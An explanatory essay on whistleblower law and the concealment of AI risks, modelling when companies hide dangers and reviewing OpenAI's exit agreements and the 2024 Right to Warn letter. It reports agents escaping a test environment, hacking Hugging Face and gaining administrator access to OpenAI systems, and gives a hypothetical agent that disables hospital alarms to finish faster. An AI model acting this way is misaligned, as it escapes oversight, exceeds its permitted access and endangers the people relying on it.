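# Whistleblower protections and the concealment of AI risks

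## Why AI companies' employees matter to the law on hidden dangers

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work. A whistleblower may report to a manager or to an outside authority. A report that the law shields is a protected disclosure, and a dismissal, demotion, pay cut or other penalty for making one is retaliation. In the United States, railway workers and employees of food companies have such protections. Employees of AI companies have far less protection, and the case for giving them more rests on what they know. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the government or the public hears of it. They argue that this gap is wider with AI because often only the people who helped create a model (the trained program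 behind a product such as ChatGPT) have the information and expertise to recognize its dangers.

### What concealment means

A company conceals a danger when it knows or suspects that its model or its own conduct is dangerous and does not tell regulators, customers or the public. Suppose Ana works for a company that sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction. Hospitals buy them to keep appointment and records systems running, and Ana tests each new version. In 3 of 200 trial runs, the agent finishes faster by switching off an alarm that would have alerted the hospital's technicians to a fault. Nobody is harmed in the trials.

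If the company ships the agent and never mentions the three runs, it has stayed silent. If it ships the agent, works on a repair and tells the hospitals four months later, it has delayed. If its brochure states that the agent never touched an alarm in testing, it has made a false statement. Laws against deceiving customers or investors are common, so a false statement will often be illegal. Silence is illegal only where some rule requires the company to speak, and delay only where the rule sets a deadline.

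OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced all of these accusations in 2026. In July, agents it was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Koch and two co-authors make the charge of delay in an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). They write that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

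The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, accuses OpenAI of making false statements. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight over its experimental testing, but "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Fischer, 2026) reports on an earlier suit that is closer to a charge of silence, in which Florida claims that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT.

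No court has tested California's allegations against OpenAI, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI responds in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

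Ignoring a warning is different from missing one, because a company cannot conceal what it does not know. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, the failure in those days was in monitoring. But a company knows things through its employees, and a warning may stay for weeks with one engineer or in a log that no manager has opened. Once Ana tells her manager about the three runs, the company can no longer claim ignorance. This is one reason to protect reports made only inside the company.

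Not every danger should be disclosed publicly. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research group, warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign powers to reproduce it. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The question is therefore often whom to tell. OpenAI has moved towards disclosing more. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, the company published a framework on 16 September that commits it to err on the side of transparency about incidents "even when significance is uncertain." The commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has kept it.

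### Why outsiders seldom find out

The evidence of this kind of danger is in test results, logs and the memories of people who attended a meeting. Ana's three runs are recorded in a file. A hospital that bought the agent would see at most one alarm fail to sound, and might well blame its own network.

Outsiders see even less of the models that a company uses only for its own work, a practice researchers call internal deployment. These can be among the company's most capable models, and it may use them to write code or do AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that the lack of transparency about these models prevents policymakers from assessing the risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found no governance of internal deployment and recommended that governments require companies to share test results and safety plans with selected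 outsiders.

The Hugging Face attack came to light because it had a victim with its own security staff, but other events have no such victim. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that some agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If the second allegation is true, only people inside OpenAI could have noticed the compromise.

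Official demands for information do not always give the government what a company knows. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to the state, as reported by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI has admitted at least 80 losses of control but has not answered detailed questions about them, and responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. In either case, the state had to know there was something to ask about before it could issue the subpoena.

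Governments have other tools, such as safety evaluations before release, third-party audits and incident reporting. Bullock and Arnold judged in 2025 that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory and was unlikely to do so soon. Audits also depend on candid employees. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists reasons staff might censor themselves in front of an outside reviewer, including fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement.

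That fear gained a concrete example in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI rejects this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decisions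 "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." The public record does not show which account is right. The remaining employees cannot tell either, and some of them will be more careful with the next auditor.

### The legal starting point for an American employee

Most private employees in the United States work at will, which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason or none, without notice or explanation, unless a law or contract forbids the reason. Whistleblower protections are exceptions to this rule, and an employee who fits none of them has no claim.

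No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, as LawAI explains. Congress has instead legislated by industry and subject, protecting railway workers who report safety violations, employees of food companies, and anyone who files a complaint about workplace safety. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty federal statutes with whistleblower terms, in addition to the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers government employees. None of these is a general law for AI. A bill to create one was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

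State law provides some of the missing protection. California's law matters most for AI because most developers of the leading models have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI calls this statute quite strong, which is accurate for reports of lawbreaking.

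Suppose that Ana works in California and that no rule requires her employer to report trial results. If the company lies about the alarm in its brochure, she can report what looks like false advertising, and section 1102.5 probably protects her. If the company ships the agent and keeps quiet, she has a danger to report but no violation. The statute then gives her little or no protection, although the hospitals face the same risk in both cases.

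Many AI dangers are of this second kind because legislatures write rules after a technology has shown what it can do, sometimes long after. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service whose legality was unclear when it started in 1999. By the time the courts had ruled on it, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005. Dangerous practices can also be legal where no new technology is involved. Nurse understaffing can endanger patients, but Ali (2026), in *Filling in the Gap*, observes that it is not usually illegal in itself; the law applies when negligence follows. California does set nurse-to-patient ratios, so a warning about the same staffing level could concern a violation there and lawful conduct in another state.

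The gap is partial. Prosecutors can stretch broad criminal statutes to cover much conduct, at least after a disaster, and California now argues that OpenAI's way of testing its models was a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. If the courts agree, more dangers would count as lawbreaking, and more reports would fall under section 1102.5. But an employee must decide whether to report before any court has ruled. An OpenAI employee making that decision in June 2026 would have had to guess at a legal theory that the state pleaded five months later.

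Courts in most states bar employers from dismissing someone for a reason that offends a clearly established public policy, and a warning about public safety sometimes qualifies. Ali describes a 2011 case, *Blackburn*, in which such a claim survived even though the reported conduct was not illegal. This protection varies by state and depends on the facts, so even a lawyer often cannot tell an employee in advance whether it will apply. A few legislatures have gone further by statute. LawAI cites Illinois as a state that protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken, and Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites New York. California's SB 53 does the same for certain very large AI risks.

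Employees' contracts can discourage them from disclosing dangers. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, forbids an employee to share confidential information, and nearly everything Ana knows about the three runs is confidential. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that uses only public facts. Companies can make either agreement a condition of keeping vested equity, the shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. At a private AI company, this equity can be most of a person's savings, and it is hard to turn into cash. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees often have to wait for share sales that the company controls. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and his freedom to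 criticise the company.

Trade secret law adds a further risk, since wrongful disclosure can lead to a lawsuit or even a prosecution. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law." Ana cannot name a law that her silent employer has violated, so the immunity does not clearly cover her.

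Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. But Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

### Five questions that decide whether a law helps

Whether a given whistleblower law would do anything for Ana depends on the answers to five questions.

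1. Whom does it protect? Some statutes cover employees and leave out contractors and volunteers. In AI this matters a good deal, because companies rely on outside testers, whose access to a model the company can revoke when they find something inconvenient.

2. What may they report? A law may cover only violations of law, or also dangers, and if dangers, perhaps only those above a certain size. Many American statutes on danger use the phrase "substantial and specific danger". Three disabled alarms in 200 runs might meet that standard, and would probably fall short of one that speaks of mass casualties.

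3. To whom may they report? Managers and government agencies are the usual recipients, and journalists are usually not. Companies have a fair argument here, since a law that protected every disclosure to anyone would let a rival hire an employee and collect the secrets. LawAI suggests that lawmakers who worry about this could protect a wide range of danger reports but only when they go to a designated government office. Conversations with a private evaluator such as METR fit neither of the usual categories neatly.

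4. What happens to an employer that retaliates? The employee can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or the old job back. Much then turns on proof, because an employer will nearly always offer another reason. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company attributed the dismissal to sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. How much an employee must prove about the employer's motive can decide such a case.

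5. Does it ban silencing contracts, or only make them unenforceable? If a contract is merely unenforceable, an employee who has already spoken can use that as a defence when the company sues. A ban makes it an offence to impose the contract at all. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has a rule of this sort and can fine a company under it even if the clause never silenced anyone. Ana, reading her NDA at home and wondering whether to call a regulator, is unlikely to know that a court would strike it down. Only a ban gives her employer a reason to take the clause out before she reads it.

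## How the chance of a report changes a company's choice to hide a danger

Whistleblower laws give rights to employees, but they also influence whether managers disclose a danger or hide it. Managers who expect an employee to report the danger have less to gain from hiding it, so a law can work even if nobody ever brings a claim under it. A small model shows how strong this effect can be and when it fails. The model assumes that the company cares only about money, since the many companies that disclose dangers for better reasons do not need deterring.

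### The company's choice

In the week after Ana found the three runs, her employer could tell the hospitals about the fault or hide it. Telling them would cost the company an amount D for the repair, the delayed release and the customers who leave. Hiding the fault costs nothing if it stays hidden, but if it comes out, the company loses L in fines, lawsuits and contracts with hospitals that no longer trust it. If q is the chance of exposure, hiding the fault costs qL on average, so it is less expensive than telling the hospitals whenever qL is less than D.

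Suppose that n people inside the company know of the fault, and that each will report it with probability p, whatever the others do. One insider keeps quiet with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reports is therefore

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same expression to estimate how long a conspiracy could survive, counting both accidental and deliberate leaks.

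Suppose D is $50 million, L is $400 million and n is 20. If each insider has a 0.5% chance of reporting, q is about 9.5% and the expected loss is about $38 million, so hiding the fault is about $12 million cheaper than disclosing it. If each has a 1% chance, q is about 18% and the expected loss is about $73 million, so telling the hospitals is cheaper. The two choices cost the same when q equals D/L, which is 12.5% here. With 20 insiders, that happens when p is about 0.67%. A law could therefore change this company's choice by raising each insider's chance of reporting from 1 in 200 to a little over 1 in 150, even though most insiders would still not report.

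The result depends on how long the company needs to keep the secret. If p is the chance of a report per year, the expected loss at p = 0.5% is about $38 million after one year and about $73 million after two. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* estimates that a secret shared by a few thousand people would fail within decades. Ana's employer may need only four months to finish a repair. The chance of a report in that time is about 3%, which makes the expected loss about $13 million. Delaying disclosure is therefore much more tempting than permanent silence, and harder to deter.

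People outside the company can also expose the fault. If there is a separate 10% chance that a hospital or an auditor finds it, q at p = 0.5% rises from 9.5% to about 18.6%, and the company no longer gains by hiding it. Audits and whistleblower protection can each make up for some weakness in the other.

Neither has much effect if L is small. If discovery cost $60 million, the company would disclose only if q were above 83%, which would require each of the 20 insiders to have about an 8.6% chance of reporting. If L is below D, hiding costs less than disclosing even when exposure is certain. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so for a company that saves $50 million by hiding, nearly all of the L needed to deter it would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers or other laws.

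### The insider's choice

So far p has been a given number, but it depends on decisions like Ana's. She will report if reporting is worth more to her than her expected loss of pay and equity plus her legal costs, minus any remedies she can expect to win.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have had a moral motive, often mixed with others. Between 57 and 67% suffered retaliation, and about half had their careers harmed. The sample includes only people who reported, mostly in famous cases, so it cannot show how many others considered the same costs and stayed silent.

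In this illustration, Ana would give up $250,000 to have the hospitals told. She thinks there is a 60% chance of retaliation that would cost her $500,000 in pay, and a 25% chance of losing $1.2 million in vested equity under her exit agreement. A lawyer would cost $50,000. The table shows how different laws change her position, in thousands of dollars.

| | No law | Protection | Protection and contract ban | Reward only |
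|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of having the hospitals told | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Expected reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Expected lost pay | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Expected lost equity | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Legal cost | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected remedies | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Net cost of reporting | 650 | 450 | 150 | 650 |
| Does Ana report? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Protection against retaliation makes retaliation less likely (40% instead of 60% in this example) and gives Ana an even chance of recovering her pay if it happens anyway. It doesn't reduce her loss of equity unless the law treats that loss as retaliation. A ban on silencing contracts eliminates the equity loss, but neither measure alone is enough for Ana to report. A reward increases the value of reporting without reducing any of its costs. The $500,000 reward figure assumes a $10 million sanction, a 20% share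 for Ana and a 25% chance that the case succeeds. With a $1 million sanction, the figure would be $50,000, and she would stay silent.

Ana also has to consider whether anyone will act on what she reports. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service that centres on this question. A whistleblower whose report is validated gains a benefit minus the personal burden of reporting. One whose report is declined bears that burden and is punished as well. The less insiders trust the recipient, the fewer of them will report. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubt that a report would lead to action. An agency that ignores reports also helps a concealing company directly. If it ignores half of them, a 1% chance of a report gives only a 0.5% chance of exposure per insider, and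 in the example hiding is again the company's better choice.

### How large a reward, and at what price

Economists have studied rewards more than any other term in Ana's comparison. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) focuses on how much a government should pay, given that whistleblowers bear a personal cost and that money may attract false reports. A follow-up, *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), finds that the smallest reward that still deters the violation depends on three things.

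The reward should rise with the ratio of the violator's gain to the sanction. In the company's choice above, that ratio is D/L, the chance of exposure at which hiding stops being worthwhile. Minor violations can therefore need larger rewards than serious ones, because the law often punishes them so lightly that only a high chance of a report will deter them.

The reward should also be larger for people who would lose more by reporting. For example, Givati notes that young employees at a start-up may need a larger reward than car workers about to retire, because they have more future employment to lose. AI researchers resemble the start-up employees. Beri and Baker point out that they may give up very lucrative careers, in an industry small enough for news of a report to spread, and suggest that AI whistleblowers might need more than the 10 to 30% of sanctions that the SEC pays. They add that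 the reward must be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, collect the reward and share the profit.

The last factor is the chance that a report succeeds. If true reports often fail, the reward must be higher to keep people reporting. The reward must also be higher if false reports often succeed, because a company that may be fined on a false report gains less by obeying the law. In Givati's model, a larger reward corrects this by bringing in disproportionately more true reports than false ones.

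*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* is more cautious. It agrees that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, but combines them with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports, and it concludes that reward programmes are not viable where courts judge such cases badly. The disagreement depends on how well officials can tell true reports from false ones. Fraud leaves financial records that an accountant can check, but a claim that an AI agent is dangerous may rest on a disputed reading of test results, which few officials have much practice in judging. This is a reason to build that expertise before offering large rewards.

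Rewards for reporting to the authorities also affect what employees report inside the company. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2025) derives that as the outside reward grows from zero, internal reporting becomes more common, peaks and then falls to nothing. A modest reward makes it believable that an ignored employee will go to the authorities, so managers have reason to listen. Beyond some amount, most employees would give up too large a reward by helping the company avoid the violation in time. This is a serious drawback for a danger like Ana's, because an early internal warning could stop the agent from shipping, while a report that earns a reward usually comes after the harm or the offence.

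### When managers can work out who talked

The analysis so far assumes that retaliation happens at a fixed rate. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) instead studies an employer or official who threatens the potential whistleblower in advance. The model has an authority that can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who knows whether the agent is misbehaving. The monitor's report cannot be verified, and the agent can retaliate if the authority intervenes.

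Suppose Ana is the only person outside management who knows about the alarms, and inspectors visit only when they receive a tip. Her manager can infer from any visit that she talked, so he can threaten beforehand to end her career if inspectors come. If the threat keeps her silent, he never has to carry it out, and the authority receives no tips even though it would act on every one.

The remedy in the model is to make intervention less informative about whether anyone has reported. Say the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana has reported, and inspectors visit after every report but also visit 20% of companies with no report. A visit then raises his estimate to about 36%. If he carries out his threat after every visit, he will sometimes punish Ana for a report she never made, which gives her less reason to keep quiet. The inspectors have to spend time on companies that nobody has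 accused. In practice they may also have to wait before acting on a tip, which is hard to justify when the danger is urgent.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's result seems to conflict with Givati's, in which a greater chance that true reports succeed always helps. Both can be true, because Givati's whistleblower suffers a harm that does not depend on how the authority behaves, while in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model the authority's reaction exposes the whistleblower. Inspectors could check a report about a test log by demanding the log and reading it, but they would struggle to verify a report that managers dismissed a warning in a meeting. When only a few people know the facts, as with many AI dangers, the threat of retaliation is probably the more realistic worry, and a legal remedy that arrives two years later does little to counter it.

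### Insiders who wait for one another

The formula for q assumes that insiders decide independently, but they work in the same office, read the same news about dismissals and often ask one another what to do. These shared influences can lower q even if the average willingness to report stays the same. Suppose that in nine companies out of ten insiders are too afraid to report, and in the tenth each insider has a 10% chance of doing so. The average p is still 1%, but with 20 insiders q falls from 18% to about 9%, and hiding becomes worthwhile again. Visible retaliation therefore helps a company conceal a danger, because it can discourage everyone who hears of it at once.

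Colleagues also have reasons not to support a report. In the NHS model, a colleague who supports one must give evidence, which opens her own conduct to investigation. Ana's teammates who approved the agent for release may know that the alarm runs were wrong but not want anyone to ask who signed the form.

Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, draw a more troubling conclusion from the same interdependence. In their model, a person may abuse several others, each of whom decides whether to accuse. When the punishment is large relative to the benefit of the crime, each victim's accusation becomes more worthwhile if others accuse too. Victims then base their choices partly on what they expect others to do, so the accusations carry little information and crime becomes more likely. One remedy they propose is a smaller punishment, which directly challenges the account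 of the company's choice above, where a larger L always helps. The challenge is strongest where each accuser has knowledge that nobody else can check. Ana and her colleagues saw the same log, so their reports are easier to confirm and they have less reason to guess at one another's intentions.

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) describes a scheme in which employees sign a statement in confidence and a trusted administrator publishes it only if enough people sign, so nobody has to go first in public. The scheme needs a committed core of early signers, a threshold that the group can reach and an administrator who will keep a failed list private. It assumes that a larger group is safer because an employer has limited time and political capital for punishing people, though the paper treats this as an empirical question. A company of 3,000 could probably not dismiss 200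 researchers without harming itself, but it might be able to dismiss five.

### How a company can push the chance back down

A company can respond to a law that raises p, most directly by paying insiders to stay silent. In the example, with 20 insiders, it could spend up to $2.5 million on each before disclosure became cheaper, provided the payments guaranteed their silence.

*Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2005) models how paying managers to keep quiet weakens their incentive to work. In the model, a chief executive oversees two divisions, each of which either succeeds or fails, and can report one more success than actually occurred. If one division fails and the chief executive reports that both succeeded, the failed division's manager knows the report is false and can threaten to reveal it, so the chief executive pays her to keep quiet. This payment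 narrows the gap between the rewards for success and failure, so managers work less hard. In a numerical example, each division's chance of success falls from 50% to 31%.

Friebel and Guriev consider the effect of stronger protection in this setting, with the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in mind. An insider who has less to fear can demand more for her silence. The chief executive then keeps less of the gain from false reporting, so it becomes less common. When it does happen, it does more harm, because the larger payments weaken effort further. Friebel and Guriev leave the overall effect on welfare open. The published article, *Whistle‐Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (2012), stresses the harm to productive efficiency.

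That result depends on insiders who will sell their silence and who hold evidence because their own work went badly. Beri and Baker's whistleblowers mostly had moral motives, although their sample would not include people who took the money. The link to poor performance fits AI dangers badly. Ana found the alarm runs because she tests carefully, so paying her off would reward good testing, at least until someone noticed what the payments were for. The rising price of silence applies better to AI. Each additional insider adds to the total a company must pay, which deters concealment even if no one reports.

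Friebel and Guriev show that a contract signed in advance, with a bonus tied to the short-term share price, can buy silence just as a bribe does. Promotion can also work. Managers may even tolerate small misconduct, because an employee who has been fiddling expenses cannot safely accuse anyone else. Ordinary share ownership has a similar effect, even when nobody intends it to silence employees. Suppose exposure would cut the value of Ana's $1.2 million in equity by 10%. That $120,000 loss raises her cost of reporting from $150,000, the figure under whistleblower protection and a ban on silencing clauses, to $270,000. She values having the hospitals told at $250,000, so she now stays silent. The ban doesn't prevent this loss, because it comes from the fall in the share price and not from a clause in her contract.

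A company can also make reports less likely through its choice of whom to hire. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, argue that rewards for reporting may lead employers to choose between candidates by how likely they are to report, at the expense of productivity, and that lawmakers should allow for this when they set the reward. In AI, such hiring could also mean that fewer dangers are found, since the researchers most inclined to raise concerns may also be the most inclined to look for dangers.

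Compartmentalisation, or restricting information to the people who need it, lowers n. At p = 1%, cutting the insiders from 20 to 10 reduces q to about 9.6% and the expected loss to about $38 million, so hiding pays again. In the example, hiding pays with 13 or fewer insiders. A smaller group also makes it easier to identify who talked, so p is likely to fall too. If p fell to 0.5%, the expected loss with 10 insiders would be about $20 million.

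A company can make a danger easier to hide by splitting the evidence among its employees, even if it doesn't reduce the number of people involved. Friebel and Guriev compare a company in which four units report straight to the top with one in which two supervisors each oversee two units. If all four units fail, no unit in the first company can disprove a report of three successes, because each knows only its own result. A supervisor who has seen two units fail can disprove it. Similarly, three testers who each see one alarm go silent may each dismiss it as a glitch. Outsiders will find it hard to object to splitting up information this way, because AI companies have good reasons to restrict access to dangerous capabilities and valuable secrets. The restriction can also hurt the company, since engineers cannot repair a fault that nobody has told them about.

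The company can also avoid learning of the danger. Ana saw three failures in 200 runs, a rate of 1.5%. If her manager had paid for only 20 runs, she would have had about a 74% chance of seeing none. The company would still face the loss if an alarm failed in a hospital, but it could truthfully say that it had not known. Protection for whistleblowers may make this response more attractive, because every danger the company finds could then be exposed. A duty to test and keep the results would address this directly, but it has to come from other laws. Whistleblower law can still help if Ana knows that her manager cut the tests and why, provided it protects warnings about missing tests as well as about dangers already found.

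## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 open letter

For Ana, an exit agreement that put her vested equity at risk was as strong a reason not to report as the threat to her pay. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI faced this kind of agreement. Former employees leaked the contracts to the news site Vox, so OpenAI's terms are now public.

### What departing employees had to sign

The obligation began in the contracts that governed employees' equity. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they did not, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and employers often ask for one in exchange for severance pay. The clause did not mention criticism, but it allowed the company to require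 a form of release it found acceptable.

The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who resigned went much further. In exchange for keeping units they had already earned, they had to promise:

- to keep OpenAI's "proprietary information" secret, including its policies, staffing and practices, unless the chief operating officer agreed in writing;
- not to make disparaging or derogatory statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation;
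- to hide the terms of the release from everyone except their lawyers, accountants, tax advisers and immediate family;
- to give up existing legal claims against OpenAI, including whistleblower claims;
- to take disputes to private arbitration, with the loser paying the winner's legal fees.

The ban on criticism had no end date and no exception for true statements. If a former employee broke a promise in the agreement, OpenAI could claim damages and take back their equity units. Someone who signed in 2024 could therefore still lose their units by criticising OpenAI's safety testing in 2030.

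### How OpenAI pressed people to sign

Employees had seven days to sign the release before it lapsed, although the equity contract allowed 60. Vox reported that employees who asked for more time to find a lawyer met resistance. An OpenAI representative told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity" and that this was true for everyone. Most former employees signed under the pressure.

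When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it might cancel his units and instead said that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers, in which a private company arranges for employees to sell shares to investors, were the main way to turn OpenAI equity into cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although nearly $2 million was at stake. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which first revealed the agreements on 17 May, reported that he had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. He believed that he had given up the money, but OpenAI then promised not to cancel the vested equity of people who had refused to sign, so he seems to have kept it. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose about eight times the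 $250,000 that Ana would have paid to have the hospitals told, and he would have gained only the freedom to speak. Very few people would do the same, so a law that relies on them will bring in very few reports.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, an OpenAI spokesperson replied only, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote that he had not known about it.

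Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 equity agreement, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, had signed the exit letter that told people to sign or lose their units. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Executives sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signature is weak evidence of what Altman knew. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025) that Altman "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

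OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ones they had signed, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Kwon repeated the pledge in a letter to senators that summer, with the same exception, according to NDTV (2024). The exception may matter because a mutual promise suggests a negotiated departure, and people who negotiate their departures are often senior or in dispute with the company. OpenAI did not lift the duty to keep proprietary information secret.

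### The open letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argue that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose these dangers, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough, they write, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated. This was a fair description of California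 law at the time, under which Ana had no violation to report if her employer said nothing about the alarms.

The letter asks companies to accept four principles. Under the first, they would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits. Under the second, they would create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Under the third, they would let employees raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected. Under the fourth and most demanding, they would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accept that employees should use the anonymous process first, once a company has an adequate one.

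Any company would find it hard to agree to the fourth principle as written, because it does not specify who decides that the other processes have failed. An employee whose manager has investigated a concern and rejected it may honestly believe that those processes have failed. The other three principles would be only a small burden on a company that has nothing to hide.

According to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, OpenAI replied that it already held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders. Office hours are useful for concerns that the leaders would welcome, but they are not anonymous and offer little to an employee whose concern is about the leaders.

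Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for calling the companies reckless while offering few details. Readers did have to take the danger largely on trust, but signatories who gave details could have faced a lawsuit. OpenAI had released its former employees only from the ban on criticism, and details of a risk are usually confidential.

### The complaint to the SEC

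Within a month of the letter, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC regulates share sales by both private and listed companies, and its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede reports to it about possible securities violations. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint public on 13 July.

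The whistleblowers' lawyers alleged four violations, according to KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They said OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also said the company required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, to keep confidential any agreements that themselves broke securities law, and to waive the money that Congress offers whistleblowers as an incentive to report. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, make the company tell past and present employees about their rights, and fine it.

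The contracts attached to the complaint are confidential, but the leaked release supports some of these allegations better than others. It does require signers to keep its terms secret, but it restricts reports to the SEC much less than the complaint suggests, because one paragraph preserves the employee's right to give information to state and federal agencies. Several pages later, the paragraph on proprietary information requires the chief operating officer's written consent for any disclosure and does not repeat this exception. A lawyer reading both paragraphs would conclude that reports to the SEC were allowed, but an employee with seven days to decide might read only the second and miss the exception.

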